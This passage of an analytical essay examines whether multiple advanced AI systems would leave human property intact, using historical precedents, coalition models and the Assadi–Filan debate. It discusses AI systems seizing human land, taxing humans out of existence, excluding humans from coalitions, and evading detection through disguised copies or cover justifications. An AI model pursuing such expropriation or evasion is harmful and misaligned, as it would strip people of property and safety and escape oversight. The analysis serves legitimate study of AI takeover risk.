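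*The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) compares two of Japan's wars with China. In 1895 Japan won Taiwan and 200 million taels of silver in a peace treaty. Russia, Germany and France made it give back another piece of territory because they had ambitions there themselves. In 1932, after foreign governments had declared that they would not recognise an imposed treaty, Japan signed only an armistice. International disapproval had apparently made a treaty worthless, but Manchuria was still valuable to Japan.

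Non-recognition can also reduce the value of a conquest. Only Turkey recognises Northern Cyprus, which therefore cannot trade directly with the European Union, although this penalty falls mainly on the people who live there. O'Mahoney also cites a finding that almost all the unrecognised transfers of territory between 1929 and 1949 were later reversed. Most of those reversals resulted from the Second World War, so the finding is weaker evidence for the effect of non-recognition than it seems. Non-recognition may still have influenced which territories the winners restored.

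O'Mahoney counted 21 disputes between 1932 and 2014 over whether to recognise gains made by force, and found lasting non-recognition in ten. This looks more hopeful than Kontorovich's result, but the two counts cover different events. O'Mahoney includes new states set up by an invader and a few cases from before the Charter, and he does not require a UN resolution. On either count, a conqueror since 1945 has had a fair chance of avoiding formal condemnation.

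O'Mahoney found that in eight of the ten disputes where other states did not refuse to recognise the outcome, states had never firmly agreed that the use of force broke the rule. India took Goa from Portugal in 1961 and called it decolonisation. It invaded East Pakistan in 1971 but promised to withdraw its troops, and most states recognised Bangladesh within months. Some of these arguments were good, but an AI system could use bad ones. It might describe seizing human farmland as debt collection or flood control, and if other systems found this plausible, they would have an excuse to do nothing.

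### Which AI systems exclusion could restrain

Exclusion therefore works only if the others can see a breach and agree that it is one. A system that drove farmers off their land would be easy to catch, but one that diluted human shares through a chain of subsidiaries might not be. Inspectors have often had similar trouble connecting oil spills at sea with the ships responsible. The others also need to know whom to exclude. Unlike Italy, an AI system might move its assets to a copy under another name and deny any connection with it. Public registers of who owns and controls what would make this harder.

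Exclusion also works only if the violator depends on those excluding it. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of Burma, which by 2011 was already so isolated that other countries had little left to withdraw. They also describe a case in which the punisher depended more on the violator than the violator did on it. Antigua won a case against the United States at the World Trade Organization and gained the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but did not use it, probably in part because more than half of its imports came from the United States.

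Exclusion could work against some AI systems and not others, even if all had equal overall strength. Suppose one system makes the chips and another supplies the power. If the chipmaker seized human land, the power supplier could cut it off at once, and the others could run for months on the chips they already had. If the power supplier seized the land, a boycott would hurt the punishers first, because they need electricity every second while it can wait months for new chips. Any system could also build its own power stations and chip factories before breaking the rule, as South Africa prepared for an oil embargo. The others would have to treat such preparations as a warning, although a system might make them for innocent reasons.

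Finally, enough members must be willing to give up trade with the violator. With only five systems, the violator would have no small neighbours to smuggle goods through. But if each system runs a whole sector, excluding one means doing without that sector. With twenty systems, four to a sector, the others could exclude a violator and lose only a quarter of one sector's output, provided the remaining three did not raise their prices too much. The violator would still lose all its trade. But there would also be more systems that might quietly keep trading with it, as South Africa did with Rhodesia.

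Exclusion is most likely to restrain an AI system that the others can identify and replace, and that cannot supply itself. It is also slow. If a system seized land from humans, a fifteen-year boycott might force it to return the land, but this would help the owners only if they had survived without it. The other systems might also refuse to give up a useful trading partner unless they feared it would harm them too.

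## Whether AI systems would spare humans for fear of being next

A robbery of humans could make AI systems' own property less safe, which gives them one reason to fear it. Guive Assadi bases his case for AI property rights, last revised in January 2026, largely on this fear. Salib and Goldstein expect peace to last as long as AI systems still want to buy human labour. Assadi thinks it could last even after humans have stopped working and live entirely on rents and dividends, as they do in the opening case.

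### From secure property to human safety

Assadi's first premise is that every complex economy depends on secure property. A restaurant owner who expects to lose the business tomorrow has little reason to clean the floors today, and AI systems that invest and trade would have the same problem. His main evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and tried to eliminate private trade. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia's civil war must account for some of this, but Lenin gave up the policy within a few years.

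The second premise is that robbing humans would weaken everyone's confidence in property, even if humans produced nothing, because it would show that a strong enough group can take what a weaker one owns. Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because people everywhere would wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing.

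The third premise is that an AI system could later find itself in the humans' position. Assadi compares the systems to Martin Niemöller, the German pastor remembered for his lines about staying silent while the Nazis came for one group after another. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and became a dissident only when the regime began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. A system that expected robbery to spread from humans to systems like itself would have a selfish reason to defend human property.

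Only a system that owns something can fear being next, so Assadi wants AI systems with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages and to own land and shares. He told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10 per cent if the world followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if it didn't. These figures are guesses. He attributes much of the remaining risk to the chance that a single system pulls far ahead of all the others.

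The example of Alaska doesn't show how well the fear of being next would protect a group on its own, because Alaskans have other protections. Filan pointed out that they own plenty of guns and would fight back, and that he, living elsewhere in America, is in much the same position as they are. An AI system's position would not be so similar to a human's.

### Robbing only the useless

Filan's main objection is that property rights are valuable because they get productive agents to work, invest and coordinate. If humans produced nothing, their property rights would contribute little to the economy. AI systems could therefore take the property of those who were no longer useful and keep everyone else's secure, and a useful system would have no reason to think it was next.

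Governments have sometimes drawn such a line. After the Second World War, Japan's government, under American occupation, forced landlords to sell it about a third of the country's farmland, and resold most of it to the tenants. Inflation soon made the payments to landlords almost worthless. The landlords had lived on rents, as humans do in the opening case, and their losses did not stop Japan's economy from growing very quickly over the next two decades. Owners who had no farmland could see that the reform did not apply to them. War Communism, by contrast, took property from the people producing food and goods.

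Assadi replied to Filan that "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" is a bad rule for anyone who plans to retire. Assadi's example ranks humans below three groups of AI systems, called A, B and C in order of increasing capability. Suppose the B and C systems propose to rob humans because humans are useless. The A systems are still useful, so Filan's line protects them for now. But they will probably become obsolete too, and they will still own whatever they have saved. They would then be in the humans' position, in a society that had already decided it could rob the useless.

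AI systems that could keep improving themselves would not be at risk of becoming obsolete. Assadi asked why humans could not then upgrade themselves too, perhaps after becoming digital copies of their brains. Filan thought this would be harder, because engineers can design an AI system to be easy to upgrade, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be. Assadi answered that upgrading humans need not be as cheap as upgrading AI systems, as long as it was possible and not wildly inefficient. But upgrades would protect the humans who could pay for them by making them useful again, and the argument was meant to cover humans who were useless.

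The argument also depends on nobody knowing which systems will be the last to become obsolete. Suppose everyone knew that the C systems were the best that anyone could ever build. Fear of becoming obsolete would then not stop the C systems from robbing the B systems once those became useless. The B systems would foresee losing their property whatever they did, so they would have no reason to spare the A systems. The A systems could reason the same way about humans, much as trade collapses when everyone knows which round will be the last.

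Filan said progress might eventually reach a limit, though he found it plausible that AI systems would keep replacing one another long after they had replaced humans. Assadi suggested that even after science was finished, changes in society could make a system obsolete. He gave the example of children's fads, where the system best at making this year's rubber bracelets might not be the best at making next year's. Such changes would probably keep most systems unsure of their future. The argument is less convincing for a system that can switch to any kind of work, and such a system might also be the most powerful one.

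### Systems that will never be obsolete

Even the strongest AI systems might not rob humans if doing so would frighten the weaker systems they rely on. Filan imagined a workforce in which the best possible AI systems do 60 per cent of the work, weaker systems do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the best systems robbed humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or, as Assadi put it, refuse to work for the same wages. Suppose the best systems pay the weaker ones 40 a year and could earn 3 a year from property taken from humans. If the robbery led the weaker systems to demand 10 per cent more, wages would rise by 4 a year, which is more than the best systems would gain from the property.

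Filan replied that the best systems could destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Americans who conquered Alaska could not use it to copy themselves, so conquest might tempt AI systems more. Assadi answered that computers are easier to break than land, and that weaker systems facing robbery might blow up their own data centres to leave nothing to steal. Small systems might also always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case the conquerors would have to build new ones. Filan expected owners to guard computers better as they became more valuable, and both agreed that this was an open question.

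In the opening case, each of the five systems supplies something the others need, so any of them could strike. But a system would strike over human property only if it thought its own property was in danger, and the line Filan draws at usefulness is meant to reassure it.

Filan also worried about a chain reaction. Each system might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing someone's property, but once one had done so, the rest would have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one system does it is about 2.5 per cent with five systems and 63 per cent with 200. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought the other systems might police the first offender to save the property system, in which case the fear of being next could motivate punishment as well as restraint.

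### Taxing humans out of their property

AI systems could take human property without breaking any rules. In an online debate about the future of human wealth, one critic imagined AI systems that favoured heavy taxes on land value. A flat could hold several hundred server racks, so a tax based on what the land could earn might far exceed what the resident could pay. The critic also imagined a tax on atoms, since the carbon in a human body would be of no value to an AI economy.

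A defender of property rights replied that humans could own shares in index funds, which grow with the economy even if the owner does nothing. This would help people who owned enough shares. If the tax on a flat rose to 50,000 a year, an owner whose fund earned 200,000 could stay, but one who had only the flat would have to sell it at a price the tax had already pushed down.

The critic doubted that a society of 8 trillion working AI systems and 8 billion useless humans would leave this arrangement alone, since the systems could vote to raise taxes until humans died out. Young people today could vote to kill the retired and share out their savings. The critic suggested that they don't because they expect to retire themselves, care about their parents, and would struggle to organise against the accumulated power of the old. Of these, only the difficulty of organising might hold AI systems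 back, and very intelligent systems would soon overcome it. The defender answered that a group doesn't do everything that would benefit it, because others could later do the same to its members. On this view, property stays secure when nobody knows who will be powerful next, provided the parties dislike risk or gain a lot from investment and trade. The critic asked how much they must dislike risk, and how large the gains must be.

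If Assadi is right about obsolescence, AI systems, like young people who expect to retire, would hesitate to vote for a tax that might later ruin them. But they might find a tax that ruined only humans. An obsolete system could perhaps store itself on a disk and pay almost nothing, while a human needs land, food and warmth every day. Because the same rates would apply to everyone, the tax might not look like robbery, and only humans would have much reason to fear for their property.

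### Which states a balance of power protects

Political scientists have studied a related fear in formal models of the balance of power, where states oppose an aggressor because it could become strong enough to threaten them too. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Niou, Ordeshook and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system of states has system stability if no state is in danger of losing its sovereignty, and resource stability if the division of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. The book concludes that states pursuing only their narrow interests can produce a stability that protects sovereignty.

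This protection does not extend to every state. In the basic theory, a coalition wins if it has more than half of all resources. A state is essential if it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. An essential state in danger can usually find a partner, because another state needs its help. If a state is not essential, every coalition that could win with it could also win without it, so the other states can divide up its resources without losing a useful ally. Niou and colleagues conclude that they will eliminate such states.

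Suppose five AI systems have 19 units of resources each and humans have 5, for a total of 100, and a coalition needs more than half to win. Any three systems have 57 and can win without humans. Any two have 38, and humans would bring them only to 43, so humans are never essential. With four systems of 24 units each and humans at 4, two systems have 48 and need humans to reach 52. Humans are now essential even though they are weaker than before. In general, a weak party matters only if the stronger parties could split into two sides whose strengths differ by less than its own. With five equal systems, humans would have to be stronger than one of the systems.

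The theory treats resources and power as the same thing. In the opening case, however, humans own a great deal but cannot use it to fight, so they would be useless as allies even if they owned a tenth of the world.

Horowitz (2001), in an article also called *The Balance of Power*, reached a more hopeful result by changing one assumption. If a threatened country must be a crucial member of the coalition that protects it, the only countries guaranteed to keep their resources are those that belong to some minimum winning coalition, meaning one that needs all its members to win. But if it is enough that some coalition can deter every threat, even countries that nobody needs as allies keep everything they have. Horowitz also lists conditions that could make the mechanism fail, such as technology that favours attackers, economic growth and alliances that are slow to change. AI systems might well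 face the first two.

AI systems that don't need humans might still join a coalition to protect them, in order to stop another system from growing stronger by taking human resources. If one of the five systems took all 5 units of human resources, it would have 24 units while the others had 19 each, and they could reasonably worry about what it would do next. But if all five shared the human resources equally, each would have 20 and the balance among them would stay the same. Austria, Prussia and Russia took this approach when they divided Poland, partly so that none of them would gain too much on the others.

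### When the robbers would turn on one another

An AI system that joins others in robbing humans may also fear that its partners will turn on it. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, study groups whose members cannot make binding promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and any part of the group with more than half of the group's power can expel the rest. Those who remain divide the resources according to their power, so each gains from having fewer members. But some of them may then expel others in the same way. A coalition is self-enforcing if no part of it could expel the rest and then avoid further expulsions within its own ranks.

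Suppose two strong parties have power 4 and 3 and a weak one has 1.5. Expelling a party requires more than half of the total power of 8.5, so no party can do it alone. The two strong parties could expel the weak one, but the party with 4 would then have more than half of the remaining 7 and could expel its partner. The party with 3 foresees this and refuses. The weak party would be next if it helped either strong party expel the other, so it refuses too, and all three stay.

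If the weak party has power 0.1 instead, the total is 7.1 and the party with 4 has more than half, so it expels both of the others. The weak party could have prevented this only if its power had been at least 1, the difference between the two strong parties.

When three parties have power 4, 3 and 0.1, the strongest dominates the other two, so the world is not multipolar. Adding a party with power 5 makes it multipolar. The table gives the outcomes under the rules of Acemoglu and colleagues.

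| Strong parties | Weak party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 1.5 | All three stay |
| 4 and 3 | 0.1 | The party with 4 expels both others |
| 5, 4 and 3 | 0.1 | The three strong parties expel the weak one |
| 5, 4 and 3 | 1.5 | The parties with 4, 3 and 1.5 expel the one with 5 |

When three strong parties have power 5, 4 and 3, fear of being next protects them from one another. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel its partner. A weak party with power 0.1 gets no such protection, because the three strong parties would still be safe from one another after expelling it. A weak party with power 1.5 does much better, because it and the party with 3 can together outweigh the party with 4. The parties with 4 and 3 therefore prefer it to the party with 5, which would take a larger share of the resources.

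The same rules suggest that the five systems in the opening case might not even spare one another. If their powers are 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2, the three weakest together have 29.7 out of 50, enough to expel the other two. The three would then stop, because any further expulsion would leave two unequal parties, and the stronger would expel the weaker. Humans with almost no power would be expelled along with the two strongest systems.

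These outcomes depend on expulsion always succeeding and involving no losses for those who carry it out. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, analyse three parties who share the spoils of office according to their power and may fight over them, where winning depends partly on chance. In their analysis, two parties may join against the third even though both foresee that they will fight each other afterwards.

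A party can gain by attacking another even if it expects to be attacked next. Suppose three equal parties hold 30 units each, and any two of them together would defeat the third 80 per cent of the time, then fight each other on equal terms for all 90. Each attacker has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with everything, which is worth 36 units on average. That is more than the 30 it already holds, even though it knows its ally will become its enemy. A party that disliked risk might still prefer a certain 30. Fear of being next is therefore a weaker deterrent among parties that are willing to gamble, though attacking is worthwhile only if the losses from fighting are small.

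### Precedent and uncertain rank

The coalition models leave out the two things that matter most to Assadi. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, everyone knows how much power each party has and can predict every later expulsion, so a robbery reveals nothing new about what the others are willing to do. Each party's power also never changes, so a strong party need not worry about becoming as weak as humans. Real AI systems would be less sure of what the others are willing to do and of how long their own power will last, which could make them more careful with human property than these models suggest.

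How much the fear of being next would restrain an AI system depends on how likely it thinks it is to become obsolete and how much it values property in the distant future. Suppose a system owns property worth 100 and would get 2 as its share of property taken from humans. If it sees an even chance that it will one day be obsolete and still own its 100, and values property at that distant time at half its present worth, it has 25 at stake. It would gain from robbing humans only if the precedent raised its chance of losing everything later by less than 8 percentage points, so even a modest effect on later behaviour could be enough to protect humans. But if the system put its chance of obsolescence at 10 per cent, and valued property that far ahead at a tenth of its present worth, it would have only 1 at stake. It would then gain from the robbery even if the precedent made it certain to lose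 everything later.

The calculation also assumes that the system's own choice decides whether the precedent exists. If the other four are going to rob humans anyway, a system that stays out gives up its 2 and is no safer later. To be safer, it would have to stop them, which it could do only with help. The fear of being next can lead systems to form a coalition, but each member has to believe that the others share that fear.

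The effect of the precedent is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on systems that don't exist yet. When the A systems become obsolete, the B and C systems will decide what to do with them, and may do whatever benefits themselves, regardless of how the A systems treated humans. Sparing humans would help the A systems only if their successors saw the two cases as alike. The successors might instead see obsolete AI systems, but not humans, as their own kind.

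## Who would count as a member

An AI system that sees others mistreat humans has reason to fear being next only if they might treat it the same way. If the systems all distinguish themselves from humans, they can keep strict rules for treating one another and none for treating humans. International society in the nineteenth century made such a distinction between members and outsiders, and European lawyers wrote down the conditions for membership.

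### The standard of civilisation

These lawyers held that only "civilised" states could belong to international society and be protected by its law. Historians call this test the standard of civilisation. *The 'Standard of Civilisation' in World Politics* (Linklater, 2016) draws on Gerrit Gong's 1984 history of the test and traces its classic form to James Lorimer, a Scottish jurist who in 1883 divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage zones. Civilised peoples lived in Western states under the rule of law. Barbarous peoples, such as the Chinese and Japanese, had elaborate governments that Europeans thought inferior to their own, and savage peoples had nothing that Europeans recognised as a government. Europeans believed this ranking entitled them to dominate the barbarous and colonise the savage.

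The basic test was whether a government could and would protect the life, liberty and property of European travellers and traders. If Europeans thought it couldn't, they insisted that their own consuls, not the local courts, judge cases against Europeans. They complained that Chinese courts strangled criminals and punished whole groups for one person's crime. A country therefore qualified largely by treating existing members well.

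*Two patterns of order in modern world politics* (Keene, 2002) distinguishes an order based on toleration from one based on civilisation. European states tolerated one another's ways of life and promoted their own only outside Europe. Keene concludes that the usual picture of an anarchical society of equal and independent states is inadequate.

Japan worked hard to meet the Western test of civilisation. It opened institutes for the study of "barbarian books" in the 1850s, and translations of the main Western treatises on international law followed in the 1860s. In 1872 its envoys wore European clothes to dinner with the British foreign secretary, and a Swedish diplomat remarked on how cultured they were for "Easterners". The reformer Fukuzawa Yukichi argued that Japan could not wait for its neighbours to become civilised enough to join it against the West, and should deal with them as Western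 powers did. In 1874, while still an outsider itself, Japan sent troops to Taiwan with the declared aim of civilising the people there. It was trying to gain membership by helping to rule others who were also excluded.

Western governments gave up their separate courts in Japan in 1899, and Britain became its ally in 1902. Scholars explain this success differently. Miyazaki (2022), in *Master Practitioner of International Law*, emphasises how skilfully Japan learned to practise international law. Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and “Civilization”*, calls the language of civilisation window dressing for power politics. In Lai's account, this language was so vague that Japan could use it to its own advantage, while China was slower to understand what was happening. Japan had also defeated China in 1895, and after it defeated Russia ten years later, few governments would have wanted to call it barbarous.

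Siam, now Thailand, was much weaker. Linklater recounts that in 1857 its envoys astonished the British court by crawling on all fours to Queen Victoria's throne, then followed up with an eight-page letter asking for forgiveness and for instruction in etiquette. Siam gave up large territories to France and Britain but never became a colony. It lay between French Indochina and British Burma, and both empires found it useful to keep it there, so good manners can't have been the main reason it escaped colonization. Fazal found that buffer states usually fare worse than Siam did.

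Most of Africa had no chance to take the test. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming African coasts, including a duty to notify one another. No African government took part. By 1914 only Liberia and Ethiopia, which had defeated an Italian army in 1896, remained independent. The European powers had divided the continent without going to war with one another over it. The rules therefore worked fairly well among members, and they made it easier for members to rob everyone else. The five AI systems in the opening case could similarly agree on an orderly procedure for dividing up human land.

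The line between members and outsiders moved as power shifted. Early European visitors to China had little choice but to accept Chinese rules, yet by 1793 a British envoy felt able to refuse to kowtow to the emperor. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that colonies need not wait for Western governments to think them ready for independence. Linklater attributes this partly to the rise of national movements and of two superpowers that opposed the European empires, and partly to a change of opinion inside the imperial countries. The weak new African states that international society later protected had only just become members.

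AI systems might set their own standard for accepting humans as members. They might ask whether human governments protect the property of AI systems, as Europeans once asked whether China protected the property of European traders. Humans could meet that standard, for example by granting AI systems the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. But AI systems might instead require something no human can learn, such as opening one's mind for inspection.

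### The Cherokee

Meeting the standard did not always help. Assadi uses the history of the Cherokee to argue that robbing a weaker people is usually a mistake. The Cherokee lived in the southeastern United States and had made treaties with the federal government since 1785. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to switch from hunting to modern farming, so that they would need less land and the United States could take the rest without harming them. The Cherokee adopted modern farming and a government much like the American one. By 1828 they had a written constitution and a newspaper in their own language. They had even fought on Andrew Jackson's side against a Creek faction in 1814.

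Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and President Jackson supported them. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but neither Georgia nor Jackson acted on the ruling. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty giving up the homeland. Most Cherokee rejected it, but the Senate approved it by a single vote. Soldiers began forcing the Cherokee west in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died.

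Assadi blames racist ideology and a government too weak to keep settlers out. He thinks the United States acted against its own interests, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers, which worsened the later Indian Wars. This is plausible, but the damage was limited. Tribes further west kept signing treaties with the United States for three more decades, probably because they had few alternatives. There is also little sign that white Americans began to worry about their own farms. In 1832, before the Cherokee had left, Georgia gave their land to its white citizens in a lottery, and the winners could sell it like any other property.

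The policy Jackson abandoned was hardly generous either. Assadi told Filan that under it the Cherokee might have kept about 10 per cent of their land, with borders recognised by the United States, and given up the rest in a "semi-coerced sale" in return for ploughs and training. He considers this economically rational but does not call it just. Filan replied that it was still partial expropriation. If AI systems treated humans this way, humans would lose nine-tenths of their land even under the better policy, and would keep the last tenth only if the AI systems could restrain those among them who wanted it. Even if the five strongest systems honoured an agreement, thousands of weaker ones might move onto human land one field at a time, as the settlers did.

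### The Tasmanians

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything served the conquerors' interests. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years before British colonists arrived around 1800, and its small population had gradually lost many technologies. He says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. He thinks the case was exceptional because the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

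But the colonists could trade and make agreements with the Tasmanians when they wanted to. According to the University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict*, the years from 1804 to 1824 were relatively calm apart from two fatal clashes early on, and the Tasmanians traded with colonists on a small scale for goods such as tobacco and tea. Fighting over land then grew into the Black War. ANTAR's *Treaty in Tasmania Factsheet* (2022) cites the historian Lyndall Ryan's estimate that the war killed at least 60 per cent of Aboriginal Tasmanians. From 1830 the colonial government moved survivors to Flinders Island, where conditions were poor. In 1846 they petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had agreed to move only after receiving certain promises.

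George Arthur, the governor who fought the war, also thought a treaty had been possible. In *An Indelible Stain?*, Reynolds (2011) quotes him writing in 1832 that it was "a fatal error" not to have made one when the colony began, since the Tasmanians understood perfectly well what a treaty was. Arthur believed compensation and protection would have prevented the violence. Reynolds allows that Arthur may have been trying to please humanitarian superiors in London as well as expressing real regret. Arthur also recommended a treaty before Britain settled South Australia, but the colonists there did not make one.

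The British government had meanwhile told its officials that if they could not otherwise prevent Aboriginal attacks, they were to use force just as if the attackers were subjects of an accredited state (So That We Remember's *march twentyeight* describes the order). The British were thus willing to treat the Tasmanians as a foreign power when fighting them, but never did so to make a treaty.

The gap in technology seems to have mattered mostly because it made a treaty unnecessary. The colonists wanted pasture for sheep, and the Tasmanians were too few to force them to negotiate for it. Britain did sign a treaty in 1840 with the Māori of New Zealand, who were far more numerous and had muskets. The Māori still lost most of their land by the end of the century. Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, partly through families on the islands of Bass Strait, and their descendants live in Tasmania today.

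### Eggs from a hen

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems that needed property rules could leave humans out of them. Two systems could agree to leave each other's things alone without also agreeing that most of the Earth belonged to humans, who could neither threaten them nor offer them much. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, think it would make no difference if humans explained that they would like to keep their property. They are also unsure that there would be several AI systems at all, since one might win outright, or several might merge or build a joint successor.

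Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI system that robbed humans would not look like a thief to other AI systems. They compare it to a man taking eggs from a hen in his barn, which doesn't make his neighbours see him as a thief or start locking their doors. An AI system could likewise be entirely reliable towards other AI systems and still take whatever it wanted from humans.

A robbery is stronger evidence about the robber's character when fewer others would have done the same. Suppose one AI system in ten is a cheat that would rob its peers, and that cheats always rob humans when they can. If nine-tenths of the other systems would rob humans too, seeing a system do it raises the chance that it is a cheat only from 10 to 11 per cent. If just a tenth of the others would, the chance rises to 53 per cent, and its peers should be wary of trusting it with anything. The hen comparison therefore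 works where robbing humans is already normal, but much less well for the first system to do so after decades in which all of them had respected human property.

Even that protection would disappear if AI systems had better ways to judge one another. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a third system to look after their common interests. A system that can read its partner's intentions doesn't need to judge the partner by how it treated humans. Humans could not join in, because they could not propose a trustworthy design of their own or tell an honest proposal from a fraudulent one.

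Assadi doubts that inspection will work so well. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, are opaque even to themselves, so two systems that exchanged copies might learn little. One side could hide a back door in a jointly built "treaty bot", and less sophisticated parties might be unable to check the design at all. This last problem would affect weaker AI systems as well as humans, so a line based on mutual inspection might leave many AI systems on the human side, with some reason to object to it.

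Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city that belongs by law to mice. The mice make decisions by running across a board with the options written on it, and the human residents must obey. This arrangement would plainly end, though nobody could say when, and Yudkowsky and Soares think human ownership of most of the Earth would be about as stable. Yet a baby, who understands as little as a mouse, can inherit a block of flats, and the tenants go on paying rent. Courts protect the baby, and their judges were once babies themselves and often have children. No AI system will have been human, so this example supports Assadi less than it might seem to.

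### Slavery beside secure property

In an online debate about AI and property, one critic pointed out that humans have denied such protection to members of their own species. From the 1700s to the middle of the 1800s, white Americans had secure property and strong courts while enslaving Black people. The critic argued that a general licence to steal is bad for almost everyone, because people have to spend more on protection than they gain by theft, but that a licence to steal from one group can benefit everyone else. It can also last if the robbers are strong enough and something clearly marks the victims, so that the robbers don't turn on one another. The critic thought the difference between AI systems and humans would be a clear enough marker.

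Slavery is a more troubling precedent than the hen. Enslaved people could speak, bargain and work, and their owners knew it. Most white Americans did not conclude that they would be enslaved next. Because the law treated enslaved people as property, slaveholders could even appeal to respect for property in defending slavery, by describing abolition as theft.

The line between insiders and outsiders did not hold perfectly under American slavery. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a person seized by a slave catcher could not testify in his own defence, which put free Black people in danger too. Many white Northerners came to fear the slaveholders' political power, and slavery ended after one group of insiders defeated another in a war, with about 180,000 Black soldiers fighting on the winning side. Humans could hope for a similar split among AI systems, but they would have no comparable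 army to offer, and American slavery lasted for about two centuries.

Another participant in the debate objected that alliances are never so simple. White Germans fought white Englishmen who were barely different from them, and each side looked for allies among distant foreigners. Assadi also doubts that AI systems would line up against humans as a group. He finds alliances that mix humans and AI systems just as natural, or, later on, rival alliances of AI systems alone. He thinks humans could help make themselves the obvious enemy by owning AI systems and denying them any rights. After the Haitian Revolution, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained in Haiti, because slavery had made a person's side in the conflict easy to see.

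### The ice-cream seller beside Amazon

Assadi's main reply about the gap in ability is that a party can share in whatever level of commerce it can understand, provided that both parties grew up in the same system of property. A man selling ice cream on a beach could not explain how Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of workers, and might not understand it after ten years of lessons, but Amazon does not take his cart. Similarly, humans would not need to follow the most advanced dealings among AI systems to own a house or sell a share.

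The example shows that a large gap in sophistication does not by itself lead to robbery, but not that property rules alone protect the seller. He is also protected by the police and the courts, which are stronger than Amazon and independent of it, and people much like him elect the government. If Amazon and four firms of the same size were the only powers in the world, his cart would be safe only as long as they chose to leave it alone.

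Assadi follows the researcher Katja Grace, who argues that people do not trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. Ants could do valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if anyone could explain the job and offer something in return. Assadi adds that people might even give mosquitoes artificial blood in exchange for not biting. Humans can understand an offer from an AI system, so on this account they would not be in the ants' position.

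Filan is less sure. He thinks a very advanced system might see humans as creatures whose most advanced form of cooperation is the joint-stock company, and who can't understand the arrangements that matter. Language greatly improved the ability to coordinate, and it would be a strange coincidence if the first species to build a technological civilisation had already made every advance of that kind. He suggests that a possible next one is running accurate simulations of other people, so that a firm could test a prospective partner in a thousand situations to see whether the partner would commit fraud.

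Assadi answered that humans might be able to do this too, using digital copies of brains. Even if some leaps excluded humans, they would probably exclude some AI systems as well, and those systems would have their own reason to fear being next. Filan agreed that this could work unless exactly one leap remained, because the systems that made it would then have nobody to fear. He thought having exactly one leap left was as unlikely as having none.

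### Growing up under the same law

Much of Assadi's case therefore depends on how AI systems and humans come together. Assadi thinks robbery is most likely if a separate and extremely powerful society of AI systems suddenly confronts human society, as the British confronted the Tasmanians. He thinks it more likely that many kinds of AI system will develop gradually and work alongside people in mixed organisations. AI systems have different strengths from humans, so each side would need the other for a long time. By the time human labour became worthless, AI systems would have built up their own property under laws inherited from humans.

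He adds that even conquerors from outside have rarely taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, which made Mexico easier to govern. Assadi also tells a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead. In all these cases the conquerors needed local rulers or taxpayers. The humans in the opening case would be no use to AI systems in either role.

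A shared legal system has not always protected those who lived under it. Enslaved Americans lived under the same law as their owners, and that law determined who was free. Jewish Germans had been equal citizens since 1871, and the same courts and registers protected their property as everyone else's. From 1933 the government used statutes, tax offices and those registers to take that property, while most other Germans kept theirs. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to an irrational ideology, which is not what people usually fear from AI. He may be right about the motive, but the case shows that a group can live under the same laws as its neighbours for two generations and still lose the protection of those laws within a few years.

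Gradual integration probably still helps. It would let AI systems acquire property, habits and business partners that depended on the existing rules, and make a first robbery of humans more shocking to other systems. How much it helps depends on whether the systems come to see human ownership as part of those rules or as an exception left over from earlier times.

### The test of the pig

Humans already live among weaker creatures, so Filan asked whether human behaviour fits Assadi's theory. Pigs cannot understand a contract, but they seem to understand, in some sense, that they don't want to be killed, and people kill them anyway. If fear of a precedent restrained the strong, people would spare pigs in the hope that more powerful AI systems would later spare people.

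Assadi first answered that animals don't keep the rule themselves. Pigs, cattle and horses sometimes kill humans, and chickens would too if they were as big as dinosaurs. He thought many more people might be vegetarian if animals never attacked anyone. Filan replied that the argument had never depended on what the weak do. Under that argument, the strong should hold back because somebody stronger is watching, and this applies to people who eat pigs whether or not pigs are peaceful.

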